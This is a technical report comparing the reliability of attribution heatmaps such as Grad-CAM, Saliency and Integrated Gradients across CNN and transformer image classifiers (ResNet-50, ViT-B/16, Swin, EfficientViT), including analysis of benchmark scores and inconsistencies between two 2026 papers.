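# How Reliable Attribution Heatmaps Are Across Image-Network Architectures, from CNNs to Swin Transformers

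## What a heatmap claims and how the networks it explains differ

An attribution heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image that gives each pixel, or each small square of pixels, a score for its part in one prediction by an image-recognition network. Warm colours usually mark high scores. Most heatmaps are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them from a classifier that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

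People use heatmaps to check what a prediction rests on. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) note that before acting on a finding, a clinician needs to know whether the network responded to a lesion or to an artefact of the scan. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) work with semiconductor wafers, where an engineer wants to confirm that a classifier relies on the defect and not on an incidental pattern in where things lie in the frame. They object to a common habit in their field, which is to train the strongest classifier available, apply whichever heatmap method takes little compute and produces clear images, and present the result as a view of the network's reasoning. That habit assumes that a heatmap method is equally reliable on any network. Whether that holds depends on how the network is built, so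 this report describes the networks before the methods.

### One output of one network

A classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, outputs 1,000 raw scores called logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. A heatmap explains a single logit, $f_c(x)$, which is the score for class $c$ on image $x$. Normally $c$ is the class the network predicted. The trained network that produces the logit is called the backbone.

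Many methods also need the gradient, which lists how fast the logit rises or falls as each number in the input changes slightly. The gradient for a colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 entries, one for each number in the image.

A heatmap for "boat" concerns the "boat" logit of one network, with one set of weights, on one photograph. It doesn't show whether the prediction is correct or whether the same network would use the same evidence on another photograph. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 heatmap methods on eight backbones and found that the ranking of methods on one backbone only weakly predicts their ranking on another. To put the maps on one scale, they took the absolute value of every score and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. As a result, the colours don't show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, and every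 map that varies at all has a brightest spot, however weak the evidence.

### The same image in three networks

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights across its input, so each output number depends only on a small neighbourhood of that input. In the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, the first convolution turns the 224×224 image into a 112×112 grid with 64 numbers, or channels, at each position. A pooling step then halves each side of the grid, to 56×56, and four stages of convolutions follow. Each of the last three stages halves the sides again, while the number of channels grows. Each block within a stage computes a correction $F(x)$, the "residual" in the network's name, and adds it to the block's input $x$ to give the output $y = F(x)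 + x$.

The last stage leaves a final feature map of 7×7 positions with 2,048 channels. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions and passes the 2,048 averages to a linear classifier. *Network In Network* had proposed this averaging two years earlier, and *Network In Network* (2013) notes that it "sums out the spatial information". For a heatmap the loss is smaller than it sounds. Averaging and the classifier are both linear, so the logit splits exactly by position:

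$$f_c(x) = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $w_k^c$ is the classifier's weight on that channel for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Each of the 49 positions contributes a definite amount to the logit. It is less certain how much of a position's features came from the 32×32 pixels directly beneath it, because dozens of stacked convolutions draw on a much wider area.

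Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dropped convolutions and applied a transformer, a design from language processing, to image patches. ViT-B/16, the "Base" size of their vision transformer (ViT) with 16-pixel patches, cuts the image into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's 768 colour values into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch's token. The network adds a learned vector to each token to encode its position, and puts one extra token in front, the class token, which corresponds to no patch. The resulting table of 197 tokens by 768 numbers keeps its shape through all twelve layers.

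Tokens exchange information through attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, which are three learned projections of the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares each token's query with every token's key. The softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by that row. Saying that one token "attends" to another means only that the first token's weight on the second is large. ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in each of its twelve layers, with $d = 64$. One image therefore produces 144 attention matrices of 197×197 entries.

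The classifier uses only the class token from the twelfth layer's output. That layer's 196 output patch tokens have no effect on the logit, and the gradient with respect to them is zero, so Nishankar and colleagues had to take their class activation maps from a point just before the last block's attention. The class token is optional, though. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens worked about as well once they changed the learning rate.

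A token's position in a Vision Transformer is also a weaker guide to its contents than position in a ResNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the early layers already attended to much of the image, as did most heads in the second half of the network. A token in a late layer still corresponds to one square of the 14×14 grid, and residual connections tie it to its own patch, but it may contain information from anywhere in the image.

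The Swin Transformer (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) is hierarchical, meaning that it shrinks its grid of tokens in stages, much as a ResNet shrinks its feature maps. It starts from patches of only 4×4 pixels, which give a grid of 56×56 tokens. Global attention over these 3,136 tokens would need nearly ten million comparisons per head and layer. Swin instead divides the grid into windows of 7×7 tokens and computes attention inside each window, which cuts the comparisons in the first stage by a factor of 64. The attention formula stays the same except for a learned term, added inside the softmax, that depends on the relative position of the two tokens being compared.

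If the windows were fixed, attention could not pass information between neighbouring squares. Swin therefore shifts the windows by three tokens along each axis in every second block, so that they straddle the old borders. Liu and colleagues trained Swin-T, the smallest version, and got 81.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with the shift and 80.2 per cent without it.

Swin applies patch merging between stages. It concatenates the vectors of each 2×2 block of tokens and maps the result linearly to a vector half as long, which halves the grid along each side and doubles the width of the tokens. By the last stage the grid is 7×7 and fits in a single regular window, so attention is global over 49 coarse tokens. Swin has no class token, so it averages the 49 final tokens and applies a linear classifier. Liu and colleagues found this readout as accurate as a class token.

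| Point in the network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 56×56×256 | 197×768 | 56×56×96 |
| Stage 2 | 28×28×512 | 197×768 | 28×28×192 |
| Stage 3 | 14×14×1,024 | 197×768 | 14×14×384 |
| Stage 4 | 7×7×2,048 | 197×768 | 7×7×768 |
| What the classifier reads | average of 49 positions | class token | average of 49 positions |

ViT-B/16 has no stages, so its column repeats the same entry. The larger Swin-B, which appears in much of the comparative work, has the same grids with wider tokens (128 numbers in the first stage, 1,024 in the last). Swin's layers are those of a transformer, but its last step is the same as a ResNet's, so the equation that splits a ResNet's logit among 49 positions also holds for Swin, with 768 or 1,024 channels in place of 2,048. Jia and colleagues build on this similarity to hypothesize that which heatmap methods suit a network depends more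 on how it reads out its answer than on whether it is a CNN or a transformer.

Four other backbones recur in the evidence. The Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021) describe in *Pyramid Vision Transformer*, also has four shrinking stages but lets every token query the whole image. It limits the computation by first reducing the number of keys and values, from 3,136 to 49 in the first stage. *MaxViT-UNet* (2023) explains that MaxViT combines Swin-like window attention with attention across a sparse grid of widely spaced tokens, and *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (2023) adds that each MaxViT block also contains a convolution. Mehta and Rastegari (2021), in *MobileViT*, mix convolutions with transformer layers in a network of about six million parameters, small enough for a phone. *EfficientViT* (2022) describes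 a network that still draws on the whole image at every position but uses linear attention, which omits the softmax. Without the softmax, the network can multiply the matrices in an order that takes less computation and never forms the table of token-to-token weights.

None of the four has a class token in the versions that Nishankar and colleagues ran in their benchmark of eight backbones, which used PVT-v2, a later version of PVT. Nishankar is the lead author of two 2026 preprints that give contradictory accounts of whether EfficientViT has a final feature map. Nishankar and colleagues write in the HiLRP paper that linear attention yields no such map, but when they checked the tensor's shape for the benchmark, they found a 7×7 grid, the same as Swin's. The direct check is stronger evidence than the general statement, so when a method that needs a final map fails on EfficientViT, a missing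 map cannot be the cause.

### What each family of methods reads

Heatmap methods fall into five families, according to the part of the network they draw on.

Gradient methods use the gradient of the logit with respect to the input pixels. They run on any differentiable network and work best when the gradient varies smoothly between similar images. Class activation methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, use the gradient at the final feature map instead. They weight the map's channels by the gradient, sum them into a coarse map, and stretch the result to the size of the image. These methods need a spatial grid that feeds the logit. On ResNet-50 and Swin that grid is 7×7, so the finest detail the heatmap can show is a square of 32×32 pixels.

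Attention methods multiply the attention matrices across layers to estimate how much information from each patch reached the class token. They need explicit softmax weights and a class token, whose row of the product is the heatmap. Of the eight backbones in the benchmark, only the plain ViT has both. Swin produces softmax weights, but in separate 49×49 blocks, one per window and head, on grids that change size between stages.

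Relevance propagation starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then those of the layer before, and so on down to the pixels. It uses the activations and weights of every layer and needs a rule for each kind of operation. Nishankar and colleagues group the transformer version with the attention methods, for a total of four families. Separating them matters, however, because relevance propagation can run without a class token but not through a layer that lacks a rule. Nishankar and colleagues found that the public toolbox for the leading transformer version had no rules for the attention in Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT or EfficientViT.

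Masking methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. They need no access to the network's internals, so they are the easiest family to apply across architectures. They are also the slowest, because one heatmap can take thousands of runs of the network.

The families also measure different quantities, so two maps can disagree even when both are correct. For example, a toy network might have a single input $x$ and output $x$ up to a ceiling of 1. At $x = 3$, the gradient is zero because a small change in the input doesn't change the output, so a gradient map would leave the input dark. Masking the input by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a masking map would highlight it.

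### What "reliable" can mean

In the simplest sense, a heatmap is reliable if its high scores fall on the object that a human annotator outlined. This property, called localisation, is easy to measure and easy to see, which explains why heatmaps persuade people. However, measuring it only compares the map with the annotator's outline and does not involve the network.

A heatmap is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network's output depends on. Researchers have no independent record of this dependence, so they estimate it, usually by hiding high-scoring regions and tracking the logit. Jia and colleagues therefore define faithfulness relative to a stated test procedure and treat it as a joint property of the network, the heatmap method and the way of hiding pixels.

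A map can also be reliable in the sense that it is stable, changing little when the image changes little. Stability alone is not enough, since a method that returned the same grey square for every photograph would be perfectly stable. Instability is also not always a flaw, because a faithful map has to change if the network switches to different evidence after a slight change in the image.

The map must also depend on what the network learned. If we replace the trained weights with random numbers, a map that reports learned evidence should change beyond recognition. A map that stays recognizable is probably tracing the edges in the photograph. Passing this check shows that the weights have some influence on the map, but not that the map reports the learned evidence correctly.

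The last property is conservation, which means that the scores add up to the logit, $\sum_p R_p = f_c(x)$, where $R_p$ is the score of pixel $p$. If the logit is 8, a region whose scores total 2 accounts for a quarter of it. Without conservation, the scores still rank the pixels but can't be read as shares of the logit. Nishankar and colleagues point out in the HiLRP paper that the heatmap doesn't reveal a failure of conservation, because a map whose scores sum to zero still has a highest pixel, and that pixel can still lie on the object. Conservation alone also doesn't make a map informative, since spreading the logit evenly over every pixel satisfies it exactly.

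Localisation and faithfulness are the pair that people most often confuse, but a heatmap can be faithful and still localise poorly. Suppose that nearly every boat in a network's training photographs sits on water, and the network has learned to recognise boats mainly by that water. On a new photograph the "boat" logit is 8, with the water contributing 7, the boat itself contributing 1, and no interaction between them. Blanking out the boat lowers the logit to 7, and blanking out the water lowers it to 1. A faithful map therefore puts 87.5 per cent of its total score on the water and 12.5 per cent inside the boat's outline, and its brightest pixel is on the water. If the boat fills a fifth of the frame, a map with the same score everywhere would put 20 per cent inside the outline and so score higher on this measure of localisation.

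A second map that neatly outlines the hull wins every localisation test, but it would lead an engineer to approve a network that will probably fail when a boat is on a trailer. A low localisation score thus has two possible causes, a bad map or a network that relies on the background, and a high score may come from a map that hides the network's reliance on the background. The score alone cannot separate these cases, so someone has to paint out the water and see how the logit changes.

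## How much heatmap localisation changes from one network to another

Most of the evidence on how localisation varies between networks comes from the benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues released in August 2026. They tested eight public backbones, trained by other teams, on 1,000 validation photographs from ImageNet-S, which adds a pixel-by-pixel outline of the labelled object to ImageNet. Each heatmap explained the network's predicted class for a photograph at 224×224 pixels, and the Quantus toolkit scored every heatmap.

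Six of the 13 methods use pixel gradients. Saliency takes the size of each pixel's gradient, and Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the photograph, VarGrad takes their variance over such copies, and GradientSHAP combines noise with a path from a baseline. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are class activation methods that differ in how they weight the feature map's channels. Occlusion, RISE and LIME hide parts of the image. The last two, Attention Rollout and AttnLRP (a form of relevance propagation for transformers), ran only on ViT-B/16, so eleven methods have scores on all eight backbones.

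### Two scores for the same map

The Pointing Game looks at one pixel per heatmap. Nishankar and colleagues drew the tightest upright rectangle around each object's outline and counted a hit if the heatmap's highest pixel fell inside it. For $N$ images with heatmaps $H_n$ and boxes $B_n$, the score is the share of hits:

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_p H_n(p) \in B_n\big]$$

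The energy-based Pointing Game uses the whole map and the exact outline $M_n$. It is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the outline, averaged over the images:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_{p \in M_n} H_n(p)}{\sum_{p} H_n(p)}$$

Because the benchmark uses absolute values, evidence against the class also adds to this total. The table gives both scores for four of the methods on four of the backbones, with the Pointing Game first and its energy-based form second.

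| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| Chance | about 0.6 / 0.18 | about 0.6 / 0.18 | about 0.6 / 0.18 | about 0.6 / 0.18 |

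The first number in each pair is informative only when compared with the chance row, because the boxes cover 59 per cent of the image on average. A randomly chosen pixel therefore lands in the box about six times in ten (Nishankar and colleagues measured 0.61), so saliency's 0.62 on Swin-B is no better than guessing. The outlines cover only 18 per cent of the image, and a map with the same score everywhere would put 0.18 of its total inside them. Going by these averages, an outline fills less than a third of its box, as one would expect if many objects are thin or if one box often encloses several separate objects.

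Grad-CAM's perfect score of 1.00 on Swin-B shows only that its highest pixel always fell inside a large, usually central rectangle, not that the map follows the object. The average object outline covers the area of about nine of the 49 cells in Swin's final feature map. Suppose Grad-CAM lights up a 4×4 block of cells evenly and the object fills nine cells' worth of it. The highest pixel can easily fall on the object, but only 9/16 of the heatmap's total, or 56 per cent, is inside the outline. The measured share is 0.51, which is nearly three times what a uniform map would get but still leaves about half of the total off the object.

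No method on any backbone put more than 0.60 of its score inside the outlines. By the energy-based score, VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones, so Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent lead is largely an artefact of the boxes. That conclusion is too strong for three of the transformers, because Grad-CAM still leads by 0.12 on Swin-B and by 0.16 on both ViT-B/16 and MaxViT.

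The two scores also disagree in the other direction on ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM++ falls below chance on the Pointing Game (0.49) but puts 0.44 of its score inside the outline, more than VarGrad does. Its maps there tend to have their highest pixel outside the outline but are otherwise reasonably distributed. On EfficientViT-B2, both class activation methods score poorly on both measures, so the whole map is in the wrong place.

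### How far the ranking of methods carries over

The best heatmap method on one network may not be the best on another. VarGrad and Grad-CAM tie for first place on ResNet-50 at 0.98, so an engineer who tested only on that network could not predict that Grad-CAM would score 1.00 and VarGrad 0.71 on Swin-B, or that VarGrad would score 0.92 and Grad-CAM 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2.

Nishankar and colleagues ranked all the attribution methods by Pointing Game score on each backbone and computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average over all pairs of backbones was 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.48. Randomly shuffled rankings gave 0.00, give or take 0.06, so some of the ordering carries over from one backbone to another. The correlation between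 ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

The published scores show a split between the two EfficientViTs and the other six backbones that the average hides. The mean correlation is 0.63 among those six, including 0.73 between ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but −0.02 between the six and the EfficientViTs. The benchmark published energy-based scores for only six methods, but they divide the same way, with ResNet-50 correlating at 0.88 with Swin-B and at −0.09 with EfficientViT-B2. The claim that rankings transfer weakly therefore applies mostly to linear attention. A ranking from a ResNet is a fair, though imperfect, guide to Swin and close to useless for EfficientViT.

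However, ranks don't show how much the scores themselves change. Integrated Gradients falls from 0.92 on ResNet-50 to 0.66 on Swin-B, and Occlusion falls from 0.95 to 0.78. A method can keep roughly the same rank while its heatmaps go from pointing at the object to doing barely better than chance.

The benchmark's significance tests support far fewer conclusions than its tables suggest. Nishankar and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks the eleven methods within each backbone and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. For the Pointing Game they do, with a corrected p-value of 0.0007. The follow-up Nemenyi test identifies which methods differ, but with only eight backbones, two methods must be at least 5.34 places apart in average rank, nearly half the scale. SmoothGrad, the top method, was that far ahead of only Saliency and Input×Gradient.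 Grad-CAM's average rank, calculated from the published scores, is about 4.1, which is far enough ahead of only Input×Gradient (9.5). The tests also average over backbones, so they don't show whether a method's quality depends on the backbone, and they treat the two EfficientViTs as independent cases although the two share a design.

### Size, training and the centre of the frame

The backbones range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size and design vary together. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to the direction of each failure. But size can't explain the large gaps between networks with similar parameter counts. EfficientViT-B2 has 24 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-50, yet Grad-CAM's Pointing Game score is 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 and 0.98 on ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are also close in size, and Grad-CAM++ scores 0.49 on ViT-B/16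 and 1.00 on Swin-B.

Separate evidence also suggests that network size alone has little effect on localisation. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) trained or fine-tuned 11 ResNets, DenseNets (another family of CNNs) and ViTs on two sets of chest X-rays and one set of pet photographs, all with outlines of the relevant regions. If an outline contains n pixels, their main measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the heatmap's n highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it. Larger networks did not score consistently higher. On the pet photographs, for example, Grad-CAM scored 0.313 on ViT-B/16 and 0.315 on ViT-L/16, which has more than three times as many parameters.

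Training is harder to rule out as a cause. The September 2026 HiLRP paper by Nishankar and colleagues also tests DeiT-B, which has the same design as ViT-B but a different training recipe. From ViT-B to DeiT-B, Attention Rollout's score falls from 0.64 to 0.48 and Saliency's from 0.65 to 0.54, while Grad-CAM++'s rises from 0.49 to 0.62. Cedro and Chlebus compared two ResNet-50s on the pet photographs, and Grad-CAM's rank accuracy was 0.373 for the one they trained from scratch and 0.458 for the one that started from ImageNet weights. A difference of 0.1 between two designs could therefore come from their training, but Grad-CAM's drop on EfficientViT-B2 is several times larger.

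The photographs are a further problem because their objects are large and near the middle. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues tested a Gaussian blob that was made without any network, brightest at the centre of the frame and the same for every photograph. The blob still reached the maximum score on the Pointing Game, and it beat every real method on two other localisation measures, average precision and intersection over union. Average precision measures how well the scores rank object pixels above background pixels across all cut-offs. Intersection over union is the overlap between the highlighted region and the object, divided by their combined area.

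A map that ignores the photograph can therefore get a perfect Pointing Game score. Such a map should find it harder to get a high energy-based score, but 0.18 is the right floor only for a uniform map. A central blob would probably score higher on photographs of centred objects, and the benchmark doesn't report how much higher. Nishankar and colleagues found in September that the share of the score on the object, minus the share predicted by the object's area, still distinguished methods. However, they computed it with boxes, so it doesn't provide the missing floor for outlines.

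Centre bias mainly casts doubt on the high scores. The centred blob would score the same on all eight backbones because the photographs are the same. If Grad-CAM's maps defaulted to the middle of the frame on EfficientViT, they would score well there too.

### Two papers and one set of scores

The HiLRP paper covers ten architectures and 14 existing methods, but it isn't an independent test of the August results. Both papers report Pointing Game scores for 90 of the same method-backbone pairs, and 82 of those scores are identical to two decimals. Seven of the eight exceptions are for GradientSHAP, including a drop from 0.86 to 0.64 on EfficientViT-B1. The eighth is for AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, which falls from 0.83 to 0.78.

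The papers nevertheless describe different experiments. Nishankar and colleagues state in August that every score comes from 1,000 images, but in September they state that the full grid comes from 100. Two separate samples would hardly agree to two decimals 82 times, so at least one description must be wrong for the scores the papers share. Some scores appear to come from only 50 images. For PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and the two EfficientViTs, 49 of the 50 August scores outside GradientSHAP are an even number of hundredths. A sample of 50 would produce this pattern because each image would change the score by exactly 0.02. With 1,000 images, about half the scores should be odd. This is an inference from the printed numbers, but they are difficult to explain otherwise.

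The conclusions these scores support depend on the sample size. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, the one odd score in that group, has a 95 per cent margin of about 0.03 with 1,000 images and about 0.10 with 100. With 1,000 images, Grad-CAM is slightly worse than a random pixel, as both papers claim, but with 100 it may be no worse. Its fall from 0.98 on ResNet-50 is much larger than the margin at either sample size. The energy-based scores, which appear only in the August paper and again with a stated 1,000 images, also fall, from 0.58 to 0.27. This makes Grad-CAM's decline between the two networks the best supported of the large differences.

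The second conflict is over how the images were normalised, which means subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation before the image enters the network. According to the August paper, every backbone received images normalised with the standard ImageNet values. According to the September paper, each backbone received images normalised with the values used in its training, because the standard values badly reduce the accuracy of a network trained on inputs between 0 and 1.

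The standard normalisation subtracts 0.485 from the red channel and divides by 0.229, which turns black (0) into −2.12 and white (1) into 2.25. A network trained only on values from 0 to 1 would then receive negative values and several times the usual contrast. This changes its features and may make it predict the wrong class. Since the benchmark explains whichever class the network predicts, the heatmap would then show evidence for the wrong class, but the score would still compare it with the outline of the labelled object. A poor score might therefore be due to the normalisation rather than the attribution method or the network's design.

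If the normalisation had changed between August and September, the scores of any backbone that needs non-standard values should have changed too. Only the GradientSHAP scores and one AttnLRP score did. Either both papers used the same normalisation and one misreports it, or the September paper reused earlier scores. The code and per-image results, promised in both papers on acceptance, would show which explanation is right.

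### What other groups found

None of the independent results below includes Swin or EfficientViT. They disagree with the benchmark most clearly about Grad-CAM on the plain vision transformer. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM does nearly as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50 (0.56 against 0.58 by the energy-based score). Cedro and Chlebus found a wide gap on the pet photographs, where the pretrained ResNet-50 scored 0.458 and ViT-B/16 scored 0.313. The ViT score is hardly better than the 0.30 or so expected from a random map, since the animals fill 29.7 per cent of the frame on average.

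Two smaller comparisons point the same way. *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?* (2023) compares nine networks on X-rays of collapsed lungs and describes the ViT maps as more dispersed than the CNN maps, with more irrelevant area as the ViTs get larger. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) shows Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for four photographs. The maps find the object in one photograph and are sparse or drift into the background in the other three. It also shows Grad-CAM doing badly on ResNet-50, with almost no response to one photograph. Four photographs are weak evidence about either network, and the paper's purpose is to promote a rival method.

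Different set-ups may explain much of the conflict. Nishankar and colleagues took the ViT's map from just before the last attention step, while the layer that Cedro and Chlebus name comes just after it in the usual implementation. If Cedro and Chlebus's classifier read only the class token, their low score is due more to the choice of layer than to the limits of Grad-CAM on a ViT. The benchmark's high score also depends on a suitable choice of layer.

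For gradient methods, the independent evidence of a difference between networks is weaker than the benchmark's. In the benchmark, Saliency's energy-based score falls from 0.44 on ResNet-50 to 0.30 on ViT-B/16, but Cedro and Chlebus measured a rank accuracy of 0.367 on the pretrained ResNet-50 and 0.343 on ViT-B/16. Both of these accuracies are close to the study's chance level of 0.30, so the ResNet-50 figure had little room to fall.

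*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a Pointing Game score of 0.361 for the plain gradient on ViT-B/16, against 0.65 for Saliency in the benchmark. It uses 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet-S classes and counts a hit only inside the object's outline, because bounding boxes give credit for too much background. The photographs and trained weights also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the use of outlines alone. AttnLRP scores 0.855 in the paper despite the stricter target, slightly above the benchmark's 0.83, possibly because each method's settings were tuned on separate validation images.

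The same paper identifies a flaw in how Quantus handles ties. Some masking methods, such as KernelSHAP, give one score to a whole superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels). If the top-scoring superpixel straddles the outline, Quantus records a hit as long as any of its pixels lies inside. KernelSHAP led the Pointing Game on ViT-B/16 with 0.961, but it fell below one of the paper's own methods when *Playing the Network Backward* instead checked a single pixel drawn at random from the top superpixel. Nishankar and colleagues also used Quantus to evaluate LIME, which scores superpixels too, so its 0.86 on Swin-B and 0.87 on ViT-B/16 may be too high.

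The ranking of methods on a single network can change with the photographs used. Among the existing methods tested on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-S photographs, two forms of relevance propagation, LRP-γ and AttnLRP, put the largest share of their score inside the object's outline (0.644 each), ahead of TIBAV, an older transformer method (0.615). On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, TIBAV led the existing methods with 0.413. In a benchmark with one set of photographs, some apparent effects of architecture could therefore be specific to those photographs.

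Heatmaps also differ among CNNs. *CAM Back Again* (2024) finds that class activation maps fit the object well on RepLKNet, a CNN with very large convolutions, but spread too broadly on ConvNeXt, a CNN with noisier feature maps. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients scores 0.92 on ResNet-50, 0.76 on ConvNeXt-B and 0.64 on ViT-B/16. MobileViT, which is partly a transformer, scores 0.90. Jia and colleagues compared two CNNs with the same balanced accuracy on wafer defects, about 0.901, and found that their Grad-CAM maps rarely highlighted even the same quarter of the image. Each network's maps also tended to favour one region whatever the input, and did not trace the defect. An engineer therefore can't predict where a network's heatmaps will fall from its accuracy or from whether it is a CNN or a transformer.

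## Gradient maps and the noise that patches and windows add

Gradient maps differ between backbones partly because the networks have learned different things. The layers that cut an image into patches or shrink it also add a regular pattern to the gradient, regardless of what the image shows.

### Five ways to use a gradient

Close to a given image $x$, the logit changes almost linearly with the pixels, and the gradient supplies the coefficients. Saliency plots the size of each coefficient:

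$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Each pixel has three values $x_i$, one per colour. The original convention keeps the largest of the three results, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Input×Gradient is $x_i\,\partial f_c/\partial x_i$.

For Integrated Gradients, the path runs in a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a blank one, to the photograph:

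$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, the difference between the two logits. SmoothGrad and VarGrad are the mean and the variance of the gradient over $N$ copies of the photograph with random noise $\epsilon_n$:

$$SG_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f_c(x+\epsilon_n)}{\partial x_i} \qquad VG_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f_c(x+\epsilon_n)}{\partial x_i} - SG_i\right)^2$$

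A two-pixel image is enough to show how the methods differ. Let the logit be $f = 4\min(x_1, 1) + x_2$, so that raising pixel 1 above 1 has no further effect, which researchers call saturation. For the image $(2, 1)$, the logit is 5, and pixel 1 contributes 4 of it. But a small change to pixel 1 leaves the logit at 5, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$.

Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, passes through the images $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. Pixel 1's gradient is 4 for the first half of the path, where the pixel is below its ceiling, and 0 for the second half, where it is above. The average gradient is 2, and multiplying it by the pixel's distance from the baseline, also 2, gives an attribution of 4. The table adds the other methods, using many noisy copies with a noise standard deviation of 1.

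| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the logit | 4 | 1 |
| Saliency | 0 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 1 |
| VarGrad | 2.14 | 0 |

SmoothGrad gives pixel 1 a little attribution because the noise pushes it below the ceiling in about 16 per cent of the copies. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise would almost never do so, and SmoothGrad would give pixel 1 no attribution, just as Saliency does. VarGrad highlights pixel 1 but not pixel 2, whose gradient is the same in every copy, so its variance is zero. Any pixel that the network uses strictly linearly stays dark on a VarGrad map, however much it contributes.

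Integrated Gradients matches the true shares here, but only with a suitable baseline. If the baseline were $(2, 0)$, pixel 1 would score 0 because it already has its baseline value.

### The grid that patches leave

ViT-B/16 embeds every patch with the same matrix $E$. The token for patch $p$ is $t_p = E x_p + b_p$, where $x_p$ holds the patch's colour values and $b_p$ is a constant that includes its position. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the pixels in that patch:

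$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_p} = E^{\top} g_p, \qquad g_p = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial t_p}$$

Only the token's gradient $g_p$ changes from patch to patch. Suppose each patch has two pixels, each token is a single number, and $E = (1, 3)$. If two neighbouring patches have token gradients of 2 and 1, the four pixel gradients are 2, 6, 1 and 3. Because of $E$, the right pixel's gradient is three times the left pixel's in each patch, and the gradient drops from 6 to 1 at the border even if the photograph is smooth there. A real embedding mixes 768 such patterns in each patch, so the repetition is less exact, but the formula still doesn't make the values match across a border.

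Swin applies the same formula to patches of 4×4 pixels. About a quarter of horizontally adjacent pixel pairs straddle a patch border in Swin, compared with 6 per cent in ViT-B/16. Swin's pattern should therefore look more like fine grain than squares, and a light blur should remove most of it. Blurring away the ViT's grid would also remove most of the detail finer than 16 pixels.

Swin forms its coarser layers by patch merging, which sends each 2×2 block of tokens through one shared matrix. By the same argument, this can leave marks that repeat every 8, 16 and 32 pixels. Attention windows could also leave marks, which in the first stage would repeat every 28 pixels, the width of a window. Nishankar and colleagues describe a fine, window-aligned texture in Swin's gradient maps, but they judged it by eye, which makes it hard to tell a 28-pixel pattern from a 32-pixel one.

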